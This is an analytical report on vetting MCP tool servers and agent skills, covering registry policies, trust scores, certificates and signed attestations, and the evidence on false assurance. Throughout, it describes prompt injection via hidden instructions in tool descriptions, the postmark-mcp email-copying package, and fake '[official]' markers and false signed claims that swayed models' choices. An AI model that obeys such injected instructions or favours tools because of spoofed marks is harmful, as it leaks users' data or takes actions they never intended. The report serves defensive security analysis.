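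Some servers can't run in isolation, including those packaged as MCP bundles, a common format for local servers. Microsoft keeps these servers out of the registry unless the user turns on the setting "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The setting is meant for testing, but a publisher could easily make turning it on a step in a server's installation instructions.

### Anthropic's connector directory

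Anthropic lists remote tool servers, which it calls connectors, in a directory for Claude users. Anyone with a paid plan can submit one. The developer enters the server's address, confirms that they have run every tool, and agrees to seven policy statements, including one on prompt injection. An automatic scan then checks compliance with the policy, after which the server appears with a "Community" label by default.

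For a "Verified" label, reviewers also test whether each tool functions, but Anthropic warns that the label "isn't a security audit". Developers can't apply for it. Anthropic selects connectors that an automatic assessment flags as highly useful to its users. This focuses reviewers' time on connectors that might benefit many people, but a connector without the label hasn't necessarily failed a review.

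Anthropic's written policy is much stricter than these checks. It requires descriptions to match a tool's function precisely, and forbids hidden instructions and attempts to make Claude call other tools unless the user intends it. If servers in the directory resemble the Python servers that Shi and colleagues examined, strict enforcement would exclude about a third of them.

Anthropic would struggle to enforce the rule that strictly because it cannot see a remote server's code. A functional test can show that a remote Notebox saves notes as promised, but it cannot rule out that the server also sends a copy to someone else.

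Bans on whole categories of software are easier to enforce. The policy excludes software that moves money or cryptocurrency, unless Anthropic gives written permission. If the directory had no transfer tools, the time-telling server that got past AgentBound would have no transfers to redirect, so nobody would have to detect its hidden instruction. The ban also excludes honest payment services.

### OpenAI's plugin directory

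OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes a review before a server's first publication. The publisher must verify a personal or business identity. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires the publisher to prove control of the server's domain by placing a code from OpenAI at a set address.

OpenAI then scans the server's tools and stores their definitions. The publisher supplies a test account, a video, five requests that the tools should handle and three that they should not. For Notebox, one of those three might be a request to delete every file on the disk. OpenAI may reject a server if the test cases fail, if the tools return personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, or if a tool that can change something is marked read-only.

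These rules are most developed for changes made after a server is published. OpenAI scans each published server daily. If a tool's description has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes. A publisher therefore can't get a hidden instruction to the model simply by changing the server, though the checks still have to recognise it. OpenAI has not published what share of hidden instructions they catch.

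A publisher also can't move a listed server to a different hostname without a new submission, but the official registry lets a server move under the same name.

OpenAI does not treat changes to the server's code this way. It stores the definitions but not the program, and a code change that leaves the published definitions intact takes effect immediately. If a remote Notebox began copying notes to a stranger after its review, the daily comparison would show no difference. OpenAI also investigates user reports and can remove a plugin without notice, but users would first have to discover the copying.

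### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, which lists agent skills for OpenClaw rather than tool servers, added much of its scanning only after attackers had used the registry. In a scan for Snyk, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that publishers had uploaded malicious skills in batches in early 2026.

ClawHub remains open to publishing. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes user reports, moderation holds, hidden listings and audit labels that range from "Pass" to "Malicious". Users can report a skill for reasons such as impersonating another or having suspicious installation instructions. But OpenClaw asks them to report vulnerabilities in a skill's own code to its publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain other people's code. The official MCP registry also distinguishes malicious servers from servers with unintentional flaws.

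At the end of May 2026, ClawHub's automated review rated 0.3% of its skills malicious, compared with 1.9% in Snyk's earlier sample. The drop doesn't show that scanning worked, because people confirmed the malicious skills in Snyk's sample, while a language model judged the later ones. The registry had also grown about fourfold, which could have lowered the malicious share even if attackers had uploaded as many skills as before.

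Xiong and Zhang found problems in a hand-labelled sample of skills that the scanning had not flagged. Most of these problems were probably not malicious, so their result is a better guide to how much risky material remains than to how many attackers got through.

### Open listing and slow review

| Catalogue | Identity | Code | Tool descriptions | Behaviour | Updates and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
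| Official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Left to others | Left to others | No test before listing | Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers |
| Docker | Known publisher or community | AI review, with people making the final decision | Part of the code review | Inferred from the code | Review of each new commit |
| Windows preview | Signed package | No required review | Tool list in the manifest | Isolation instead of testing | Signatures allow revocation |
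| Anthropic | Publisher must control the addresses it uses | Out of reach on remote servers | Automatic policy scan | Test of each tool, for "Verified" only | Ongoing review, but tools can change |
| OpenAI | Verified person or business, and domain | Out of reach on remote servers | Automated checks | Test cases | Daily scan of definitions; removal without notice |

The official registry's operators keep it open partly because their capacity is limited. Model Context Protocol (2025) also argued at the registry's launch that different users need different things, so each marketplace should choose servers for its own users from one shared list. A bank and a hobbyist, for example, would probably disagree about which servers are acceptable. This arrangement depends on someone downstream checking the servers, and a host that reads directly from the official list skips that check.

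Reviewing every release by hand would take about 610 hours a day, or 76 people working eight-hour shifts, if a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 3,657 daily releases that MCP Observatory counted. Anthropic describes its "Verified" review as slower than ordinary listing. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long its reviews take or accept requests to speed them up.

Slow review, like pinning, delays security fixes. OpenAI avoids this by letting code fixes go live at once, but harmful code changes can go live just as quickly. Because OpenAI has no access to the code, it can't release fixes quickly while holding back harmful changes. Docker can, at least in principle, because its reviewers read each change before users receive it.

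Strict directories also shape what developers build. Notebox is a local program, and Anthropic now accepts local servers only as part of a plugin. OpenAI's usual route requires a public internet address. The developer could turn Notebox into a remote service to qualify, but then neither reviewers nor users could inspect the code that handles the notes.

Users can bypass the directories. Claude accepts any remote server's address as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed, and Windows in developer mode can relax its checks. A publisher rejected by every directory can still post its server's address or installation command on a website and ask people to paste it in.

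## What would a security score or a certificate vouch for?

Most scores and certificates for tool servers vouch for something narrower than safety, such as who published a server or whether a scan found known flaws. Few provide evidence about what a server does with a user's data. A signature is much harder to fake than a good score, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious server.

### Five claims a mark can make

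A badge on Notebox, the invented note-taking server, could support any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The last column of the table shows whether postmark-mcp 1.0.16, the first version that secretly copied its users' emails, would have qualified.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Would postmark-mcp 1.0.16 have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| A known party published the server | Proof that the publisher controls an account or domain | Yes for the npm account, no for Postmark |
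| Nobody has altered the code since its release | A signature or hash that covers the files | Yes, because the publisher added the harmful line |
| A scan found no known flaws | The scanner and its settings, the version scanned and the date | Yes, if the scanner only looked up reported problems |
| The developer followed a sound process | Records of reviews, tests and fixes | Possibly, since a thief can write tests too |
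| The server behaves as declared | A comparison of its code or actions with its description | No, if the tester noticed the second recipient |

Existing marks mostly support the first three claims. The official registry checks control of a name, Docker signs the containers it builds, and scanning services issue badges based on their findings.

For the fourth claim, there is a long-running badge programme for open-source projects. Its site, bestpractices.dev, lists a tool server called noyalib-mcp, which edits configuration files. Projects answer questions about their own practices, so the badge depends largely on their honesty.

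The fifth claim has the least evidence. Even the functional tests at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly show that tools do what they should, not that they do nothing else.

### Attested, reported and inferred signals

Two marks can support the same claim with evidence of very different quality. MCP Observatory, the scanning service that Schipper operates, therefore labels each signal by the type of evidence behind it. An attested signal has a record that anyone can verify, such as an entry in a vulnerability database. A reported signal is someone else's statement that the service has not confirmed. An inferred signal is a guess based on a pattern or keyword.

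| Kind of signal | Examples among 74,101 servers on 6 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attested | 2,122 servers with a build attestation |
| Reported | 18,946 servers with a signal from the official registry, 51 with a directory listing |
| Inferred | 45,525 findings on 17,852 servers |

A build attestation is a signed record of how a package was built and from which source code. Fewer than 3% of the servers have one, partly because a server needs a package to have an attestation, and Schipper counts only 5,143 servers with a package on npm or PyPI. That count may be too low, because by Afsar's figures about 12,000 servers in the official registry alone offered more than a remote address, though some of them use other package formats.

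The inferred signals are mostly trivial. More than half of the 45,525 findings came from a single code pattern of the lowest severity. The service also searches for keywords that suggest powerful permissions, and found none on 82% of the servers whose tools it had recorded. Schipper warns that this does not mean 82% of servers are safe.

MCP Observatory also displays "insufficient evidence" instead of a grade when a server would earn an A or a B but the service has never read its source code. This applied to 1,944 servers. Other services could easily copy this rule, which would keep them from treating a failed or missing scan as a clean one.

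"Attested" describes the strength of the evidence, which can be favorable or unfavorable to the server. For example, a confirmed vulnerability is also attested. A build attestation reliably links a package to its source code, even if that code is malicious.

### What goes into a score

Some scores measure very little about security. The software company Archestra gives each server in its catalogue a score from 0 to 100. Chi's *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works* breaks this down into 40 points for protocol features and 20 each for GitHub activity, documentation and code quality. The GitHub points depend on stars, contributors and reported issues. Code quality covers dependencies, automated builds and published releases. Part of the documentation score depends on whether the developer links back to Archestra's catalogue or badge.

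Notebox would score badly under this formula. It would get 8 points for offering tools, 4 for supporting local connections, and none for GitHub activity, because it has one developer, few stars and no reported issues. Full marks for documentation and code quality would bring its total to 52. The score could stay at 52 even if the developer then added a line of code that sent every note to a stranger.

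The developer could raise it by adding features that Notebox doesn't need. Sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model, is worth 5 points. But Acharya and Gupta list sampling as a channel through which a malicious server could extract information from the conversation. Another 3 points are for Roots, the feature that the protocol's maintainers are retiring. OAuth, the login standard, is worth 2. (The points for individual features add up to 42, although the maximum for the category is 40.)

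Chi acknowledges these limits, calling the score a filter, "not a safety stamp", and saying that even a server with 95 points needs an independent review before it gets access to anything important. The name "trust score" is still a problem, because Archestra's *MCP Catalog & Trust Score* presents the number as a measure of trustworthiness. Another version of the page describes the servers as "ranked by implementation quality", which fits the formula much better, but still calls the number a trust score.

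Other scores measure whether a server works. According to agentstatus.dev's *How we rank public MCP servers from the outside*, the site calculates a server's health from a week of test calls:

health = 0.35 × reachability + 0.30 × tool success + 0.20 × speed + 0.15 × protocol conformance

Poor results with particular host applications can then cut the score by up to half. The score is useful to someone who needs a dependable server, but a remote server that sent each email promptly and also copied it to a stranger would lose no points.

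A similar problem affects scores based on agents' reports. Dominion Observatory's *Comparing MCP Trust Scoring Platforms* (2026) argues that four rival scores rely on static information, such as repository data and tool definitions, while the company's own score uses reports from agents that call the servers. It points out that a well-documented tool can score highly on a rival's scale even if its server returns only errors. This criticism is fair, but agents can report only what they notice, and an agent using the malicious postmark-mcp would have reported a string of successful calls.

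### How averaging can hide a severe flaw

Even a score that includes security can hide a serious problem. CraftedTrust, a company that scores and certifies tool servers, divides 100 points among twelve categories, based on 63 checks. "Tool integrity", which covers prompt injection, tampering and hidden behaviour, is worth 10 points. A server with zero for tool integrity and full marks for everything else would score 90, an A.

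Lower grades leave room for more failures. The example program in CraftedTrust's *API Documentation* makes an agent refuse servers graded D or F and connect to the rest. A CraftedTrust software package, *@craftedtrust/mcp-config*, includes a function called `isSafe` that accepts a C or better by default. Under the published weights, a server could score zero for tool integrity, network behaviour, permission scope and input validation and still get 64 points, which is a C.

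Any scheme that averages several areas can have this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed a scanner called RiskRubric that would grade servers from A to F across five domains. The meaning of its grades will depend heavily on how it combines the domains.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers. The first server has a poisoned tool description but excellent documentation. The second has accurate tool descriptions and is fairly secure, but has little documentation. Each area counts for a quarter of the score, and the letter grades use CraftedTrust's boundaries.

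| Area | Poisoned server | Honest server |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 0 | 90 |
| Code security | 100 | 90 |
| Documentation | 100 | 40 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 75 (B) | 67.5 (C) |
| Score with a cap | 39 (F) | 67.5 (C) |

The average ranks the poisoned server higher. A cap prevents this by limiting the total whenever a server has a severe flaw:

score = min(average, cap)

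Here the cap is 39 for a server with a severe flaw and 100 for any other, so no amount of documentation can lift the poisoned server above an F. The registry census's severity formula also prevents documentation from offsetting a flaw, because it only adds up problems and gives no credit for anything else.

But a cap makes false alarms more harmful. If each of the census's command injection alarms triggered the cap, about five servers without the flaw would fail for every server that had it. A cap therefore makes sense for findings that a person or a successful test attack has confirmed, and perhaps for the few rules that are nearly always right. A cap also doesn't help when the scanner misses a severe flaw.

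### Paid certification

A publisher can pay CraftedTrust to look more closely. CraftedTrust's *For Publishers* lists these options:

| Option | Price | What the publisher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free scan | $0 | Public score and summary of findings, no certificate |
| Assisted review | $149 once | Help with a complex setup and one retest, no certificate |
| Standard certification | $399 a year per server | Certification review, badge, monthly rescans |
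| Premium certification | $999 a year per server | Deeper review, weekly monitoring, quarterly checkpoint |

CraftedTrust states that publishers pay for a review, not a particular outcome. The certifier still depends on fees from the publishers it assesses, as auditors in many industries do. A published failure rate would help buyers judge how strict the reviews are.

The rescans are too infrequent to reliably catch an attack like postmark-mcp. A monthly scan could easily have missed the eight days before Koi Security's report. A weekly scan would have run during that period, but would have helped only if it could detect the added line.

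Certification and the score also measure different things. CraftedTrust rates the depth of its evidence on four levels: basic listing information, a check of the package, contact with the live server, and a manual review. A certificate mainly indicates deeper evidence. In *CraftedTrust*, an April 2026 copy of the company's home page on a server directory, CraftedTrust's own server is "Premium Certified" with a score of 78, while several uncertified servers score 90 to 92. A buyer who assumed that certified servers were the best would rank these in the wrong order. CraftedTrust also certified its own product here, which is not independent certification in any ordinary sense.

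In an earlier listing, also titled *CraftedTrust*, the company invited publishers to use a badge to prove that their server was "safe, transparent, and trustworthy". Its API documentation instead describes scores and findings as "decision support, not guarantees", which is much closer to what the method can support.

### A signed document that the host checks

Badges are for people to read, while an attestation is a signed statement that a host can verify automatically before the model uses any tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system for the agent software Enclawed. The motivation was that connecting an agent to Google's Gmail server in the usual way gives the model every tool the server offers, which might include one that deletes all the user's messages.

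Suppose that a company wants its agent to use a remote version of Notebox for internal documents. The process would work as follows:

1. Notebox's operator prepares a short document with the server's identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive level of data it may handle, such as "internal" or "confidential".
2. Someone whose key the company trusts signs the document. Any later change to the signed text makes the signature invalid.
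3. The operator publishes the document at a fixed address on the server's website.
4. Before using Notebox, the company's host downloads the document and looks up the signer in its trust root. This is the company's own list of accepted keys, with the levels of data that each key may approve. The host locks the list when it starts, so an attacker can't add a key while it runs.
5. The host confirms that the document is for an MCP server, that the signer's key has not expired and may approve the stated level, and that the signature is valid.
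6. It then checks that the level is high enough for the planned use and, if the document names particular web addresses, that Notebox is at one of them.
7. If any check fails, a host in strict mode refuses the connection. In the more permissive mode, it reports the failure as a warning and lets the company decide.

The company also keeps a list of allowed tools for each server, so passing these checks does not give the model access to all of Notebox's tools. The host blocks any other call before it reaches the network. The host also records its decisions in a log designed to reveal tampering.

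Metere tested the system with attacks generated by a language model. The host blocked all 27,025 altered tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. This was to be expected, because the model had no trusted key and the host accepts only exact tool names. The test is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but it did not examine whether servers that pass them are safe. Metere acknowledges that the system can't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer.

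The signed document includes a version number but no hash of the server's code or tool definitions, so Notebox's operator could replace the whole program and keep serving the same valid document. The document has no expiry date of its own, and there is no way yet to revoke it. The list of permitted web addresses is optional, and without it, someone could copy the document to another server, where the signature would still be valid.

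Adoption is another difficulty. Google's Gmail server publishes no such document, so Metere's host skips this check for it and relies on a signed configuration supplied with the host software. Local servers usually have no website to publish one on. Metere suggests that a server could instead send the document during the protocol's opening handshake, but the July 2026 revision of MCP removed that handshake.

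The list of allowed tools may be more useful than the signature, since it needs no cooperation from the publisher. If a hidden instruction causes the model to try to delete every message, the host can block the call whether or not there is a signature.

### Signed tool records in a public log

Acharya and Gupta propose signing each tool separately. A tool's record would contain its version, the time, and hashes of its definition and dependencies, all signed with the server's own key. The records would go into a log modelled on certificate transparency, the system of public logs that lets website owners discover certificates issued for their domains without their permission.

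Before each call, the host would verify the signature, compare the tool's current definition with the approved hash, check that the version had not gone backwards, and compare the dependencies with a list of known good ones. If hosts accepted only logged records, a publisher could not secretly show a harmless definition to scanners and a poisoned one to a single victim, because both would appear in the log.

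| | Attested Tool-Server Admission | Signed tool records |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Someone the host's operator trusts | The server |
| What the signature covers | Identity, version, data level and any listed web addresses | Each tool's definition, version and dependencies |
| Changed tool description | Not detected | Detected |
| Changed code behind the same description | Not detected | Not detected |
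| Status | Working software | Design only |

Neither proposal would have detected the new line in postmark-mcp, because neither signature covers the package's own code. The publisher could have signed a valid record for version 1.0.16. A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved certain data and that nobody has changed the data since, but not that the key's holder is honest or competent. Acharya and Gupta similarly distinguish confirming that a definition is unchanged from confirming that the tool still does what it claims.

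A hardware signature could provide stronger evidence about remote servers. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains how some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter through software. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program. If remote Notebox ran this way, an outsider could confirm that it was running the published source code, which is impossible to check otherwise.

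Siddique describes cMCP, a project that covers the gateway between an agent and its tool servers. It can prove which tools the agent called and which rules the gateway applied to each call. No such proof exists yet for the servers themselves, but the project plans to extend its proof to them and to add a public log of the records.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Siddique notes that researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated systems with a device costing less than $1,000, although the attack requires physical access to the machine. This is a particular concern for tool servers, because a dishonest publisher may own the machine. And if the published code has a security hole, the chip will still confirm that the server is running that code.

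### Independent audits and official guidance

Larger certification schemes assess other things. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents with more than 50 safeguards, quarterly tests by outside firms and annual certification, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes one part of the process, in which BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits an organisation's policies, processes and operational controls.

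Such an audit could improve how a company chooses tool servers. CraftedTrust reports that an April 2026 update to AIUC-1 put more emphasis on approved interfaces and on monitoring third-party access. But if a certified company's agent uses Notebox, the certificate covers that agent and doesn't certify that Notebox is safe for anyone else.

The first official MCP certification certifies people, not servers. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* announced it in September 2026. Candidates take a two-hour multiple-choice exam, 24% of which covers security and governance. Notebox's developer could pass and truthfully claim to be certified in MCP without anyone having looked at Notebox's code.

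Official advice relies more on an organisation's own checks than on scores or certificates. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends that organisations choose actively maintained servers and run them locally where possible. It advises organisations that have a code-auditing process to apply its strictest level to tool servers. It also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of the servers they use, with versions and known security problems.

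The NSA recommends precautions even for servers that have passed a review. It warns that an approved server can change without users noticing, and advises treating a tool's output as untrusted even when it comes from a vetted component. It also recommends denying servers access to files and networks they don't need, and filtering outgoing connections.

*A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, similarly combines vetting with isolation, minimal permissions and human oversight. A hobbyist who wants to use Notebox probably can't audit its code, but can run it in a container that exposes only one folder.

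## Do scores and certificates give false assurance?

False assurance is having more confidence in a server than a check of it supports. Scores and certificates for tool servers probably create some, but nobody appears to have measured how much. The best evidence comes from website trust seals, safety labels on machine-learning models, and tests of AI agents.

A score or certificate can mislead in three ways. The first is overreading, where people or agents take it to mean more than the check covered. For example, they may take "no known flaws in dependencies" to mean that Notebox keeps its users' notes private. The second is what economists call adverse selection, where weak or dishonest publishers are keener than good ones to get a score or certificate. The third is gaming, where publishers raise a score without making the server safer. Overreading can happen even when the check is accurate,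 while adverse selection and gaming make the score or certificate less informative.

### How people respond to marks

No published study seems to have shown people the same tool server with and without a badge and compared their choices. The closest is *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), which interviewed 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students, after they used an imitation server directory. At least 14 indicated that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could raise their trust and make them less watchful. The researchers did not vary the icons, so the interviews can't show how strong the effect is.

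The participants were also poor at spotting malicious servers themselves. Four of the 13 servers in the directory were malicious. Before learning this, participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. That is about what chance would produce, since they chose about three servers each and three random picks would include a malicious one 71% of the time. After learning that four servers were malicious, they correctly identified 23 of a possible 80, or 29%.

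The researchers also submitted a weather server to three directories, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. They hid a suspicious function in its code behind a misspelled name, but stated in the documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three directories listed it, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The hidden function did nothing harmful, so the label was arguably true, but a reviewer who had read the documentation would surely have asked questions.

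Survey evidence suggests that wording also affects how safe people feel. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 machine-learning practitioners who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. Respondents also rated their comfort with code that loads a model in Keras, a machine-learning library. When the code turned on an option called `safe_mode`, the average rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8.

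Digregorio and colleagues had found several ways to run such code with `safe_mode` on. Some of the added comfort was justified, because the option blocks one well-known attack. The survey can't show how much of it was justified and how much came from the option's name.

### How AI agents respond to marks

Agents also choose and install software, and they seem to ignore most trust marks. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked AI coding assistants to install six research software projects. Most copies of the projects came with a signature, a build attestation or other evidence of origin, and some were signed by the wrong party. The assistants opened such evidence before installing or giving up in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify it.

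In those trials, a forged signature would have given the assistants almost no false assurance, but a valid one was equally useless. The task may have encouraged them to give signatures little weight, because each assistant received one copy to install and didn't have to choose between packages.

An agent that does notice a signature can misunderstand what it proves. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave models pairs of competing software packages, one of which falsely described the other as abandoned or otherwise deficient. The models chose the package making the false claim all 72 times without a signature and 69 of 72 times with a valid one. In 36 of the 72 replies with a signature, the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature confirms only who published a package. The test doesn't show that the signature changed any decision, since the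 models already chose that package every time without it.

Publishers can also type a fake mark into a tool's metadata. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested four small open-weight models with useless tools that carried markers such as "[official]" and "[enterprise]". They estimated that the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds in at most 20% of trials.

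That figure sounds worse than it is, because an agent that chose correctly 85% of the time would make ten correct independent choices in a row only about 20% of the time. The useless tools also copied the inputs of real ones and adapted to the agent's previous choice, so the test can't isolate the effect of the markers. A host could make such imitations less convincing by showing genuine markers in a separate field that publishers can't edit.

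### "Nothing found" and "never examined"

A dashboard can show the same green badge for a server that a scanner found clean and for one it never examined. Schipper reports that every dashboard he had seen made this mistake. It could affect many servers, since even Schipper's MCP Observatory had read the source code of only 66,212 of its 74,101 servers, leaving about 11% unread.

Digregorio and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing machine-learning models. The site runs several scanners on each file and displays the most severe result. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded six working exploits, three for Keras and three for Skops, another library for saving and loading models. The site labeled three of them "Unsafe" and gave one no label because a scanner never finished.

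The remaining two were labelled "Safe". Both used the Skops file format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner returned "No issue" and another "not a model". Hugging Face displays the most severe result, which is sensible if at least one scanner can read the file. None could read these two, so Hugging Face labelled them "Safe" without evidence that they were.

A scan that fails partway can also give false assurance. The server directory MCPBundles combines fixed rules with a language-model judge that looks for prompt injection. If the judge fails or takes longer than 25 seconds, it returns an empty list, and MCPBundles still publishes the findings from the rules. Unless the result records the failure, a user can't tell whether the empty list means that the judge found no injection or that it never finished. An attacker might try to cause a timeout, perhaps with a very long tool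 description.

Some services avoid false assurance by giving low scores to servers they can't audit. According to *We Analyzed the Security of MCP Servers in Our Index*, SkillsIndex gives these programs its lowest score, one out of five, whatever else it knows about them. A closed-source server from a careful company therefore scores the same as one that exposes its users' API keys. Users who discover this may start to ignore low scores, even those that reflect known problems.

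Researchers can also mistake a scanner's verdict for the truth. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) wanted to use information available before a security scan to predict which remote servers were safe. Of 76 reachable servers, 63 required a login and six had connection failures, so the scanner could examine only seven. Sohail used a score of at least 70 out of 100 as the ground truth for "safe". All seven passed, which left no unsafe servers to predict, as Sohail acknowledges.

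The method would have been unsound even with thousands of servers. If the scanner missed a poisoned description, the study would record that server as safe, and a prediction that made the same mistake would count as correct. The seven passes also reveal little about other servers, because this result would be statistically plausible even if the scanner flagged up to about a third of them. At least one of the seven offered no tools at all, so the scanner had no tool descriptions to check when it rated that server "safe".

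### When weak publishers seek the mark

A mark should raise a user's confidence only if trustworthy publishers get it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(mark | trustworthy) > P(mark | untrustworthy)

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether certification gives false assurance by studying two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, on about half a million popular websites. The safety data came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware.

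| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type of web address, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The BBBOnLine result looks better, but it is based on three untrustworthy sites and could be due to chance.

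Edelman attributes the difference between the seals to how each organisation reviewed applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had not concluded that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices. Both organisations charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so the fees alone can't explain the difference.

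TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. Both sides could be right, because a review can improve every site it certifies and still leave the certified group worse than average if the applicants were much worse to begin with.

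A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor penalised sites for things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, such as bundling adware and sending large amounts of email. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users take a seal as a sign of good conduct generally. If he is right, some of the harm came from users reading too much into the seal, as well as from adverse selection.

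Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on tool servers. A study would need roughly 700 certified and 700 uncertified servers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as TRUSTe's. The safety data would have to come from someone other than the certifier, because otherwise the comparison would only repeat the certifier's own verdicts.

Adverse selection seems most likely where a mark depends on publishers' own statements. *The MCP Security Standard*, a server directory's rating scheme, lets publishers submit their servers' security details and rechecks a random 10% each quarter. A false claim that passed the initial review would have about a 66% chance of going unchecked for a year (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The penalty is a public reduction in score, which might deter an established company but not a thief who can publish again under another name.

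### Improving the score instead of the server

A publisher can sometimes get a better grade by rewriting a server's tool descriptions. SpiderRating bases 35% of a server's score on the quality of these descriptions, 35% on security analysis and 30% on factors such as maintenance, popularity and the licence. The company offers a command that rewrites the descriptions automatically. In SpiderRating's tests, this raised the description score from 3.1 to at least 7.5 out of 10 without any change to the code.

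With a weight of 35%, that adds about 1.5 points to the total. A D covers scores from 2 up to 4, so any server that starts above about 2.5 could reach a C this way. SpiderRating presents this as a benefit, which it is for an honest publisher, because clear descriptions help an agent choose the right tool. But clearer descriptions would not fix a command injection flaw.

A malicious publisher could use the same command to rewrite a tool's description, which could bring the server both a higher grade and more victims. SpiderRating warns that a better-sounding description can get an agent to choose a malicious tool over others. However, SpiderRating applies hard constraints to grades when its scanner finds critical security issues.

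Raising a score isn't always gaming. If Notebox's developer raises the server's grade by fixing the flaw in how it handles file names, users benefit even if the developer cares only about the grade. Gaming is easiest where a score rewards changes that don't make the server safer.

### The case for marks

Marks are most useful against careless mistakes by honest publishers, which are far more common than attacks. In the hypothetical registry from the earlier base-rate example, a server that passed a scan had about a 0.9% chance of having a serious vulnerability, down from 7.6% before the scan. A user who knew only that a server had passed would have good reason to prefer it to an unscanned one.

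A public grade can also give publishers a reason to fix mistakes, since a bad one may put off users. If TRUSTe's account is accurate, even that lenient reviewer got every site it certified to change something. No comparable study seems to have measured whether badges lead tool-server developers to fix more flaws.

Automatic scanning can cover far more software than any buyer could inspect. According to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite, by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of those issues were probably false alarms, since the scanner also flagged harmless test models that contained custom code. But it detected one of the researchers' Keras exploits that Hugging Face's other scanners missed, after Protect AI had added rules for that type of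 attack.

Buyers who can't audit code have few alternatives to scores and certificates. In the *Beyond the Protocol* experiment, 14 of the 20 participants relied mainly on reading source code, yet the group found only 29% of the malicious servers, even after a warning. A check that kept out half of the malicious servers would do better, so such people would install fewer of them even if the resulting score or certificate made them stop looking altogether.

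That argument depends on people giving a marked server no more access than an unmarked one. Someone who trusts a certificate might connect Notebox to tax records and company email that they would otherwise have kept separate. The expected harm is the chance that a server is bad multiplied by the damage it can do. If a mark halves that chance but leads users to expose twice as much, the expected harm stays the same. A useful experiment would therefore record both which servers people install and what they let those servers reach.

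### Which remedies would help?

Six changes could reduce false assurance, but none deals with all of its causes.

| Remedy | Effect on overreading | Effect on adverse selection | Effect on gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Helps those who read it | Little | Little |
| Version and expiry date | Keeps an old result from covering new code | Little | Prevents a publisher from passing once and then changing the server |
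| "Insufficient evidence" label | Separates unexamined servers from clean ones | Removes the advantage of hiding code | Removes the advantage of making a scan fail |
| Published error rates | Show how much a pass is worth | Expose lenient certifiers | Help if testers include servers designed to pass |
| Revocation | Ends the mark after a problem comes to light | Deters publishers with a reputation to lose | Punishes gaming that someone detects |
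| Payment that does not depend on passing | Little | Removes one reason for leniency | Little |

A badge can easily state its scope. One on Notebox could read "dependencies of version 1.2 scanned on 3 November; behaviour not tested" instead of "safe". But people may not read it. Nine of the 20 participants in *Beyond the Protocol* admitted that they no longer looked closely at warnings and permission requests after their first few uses.

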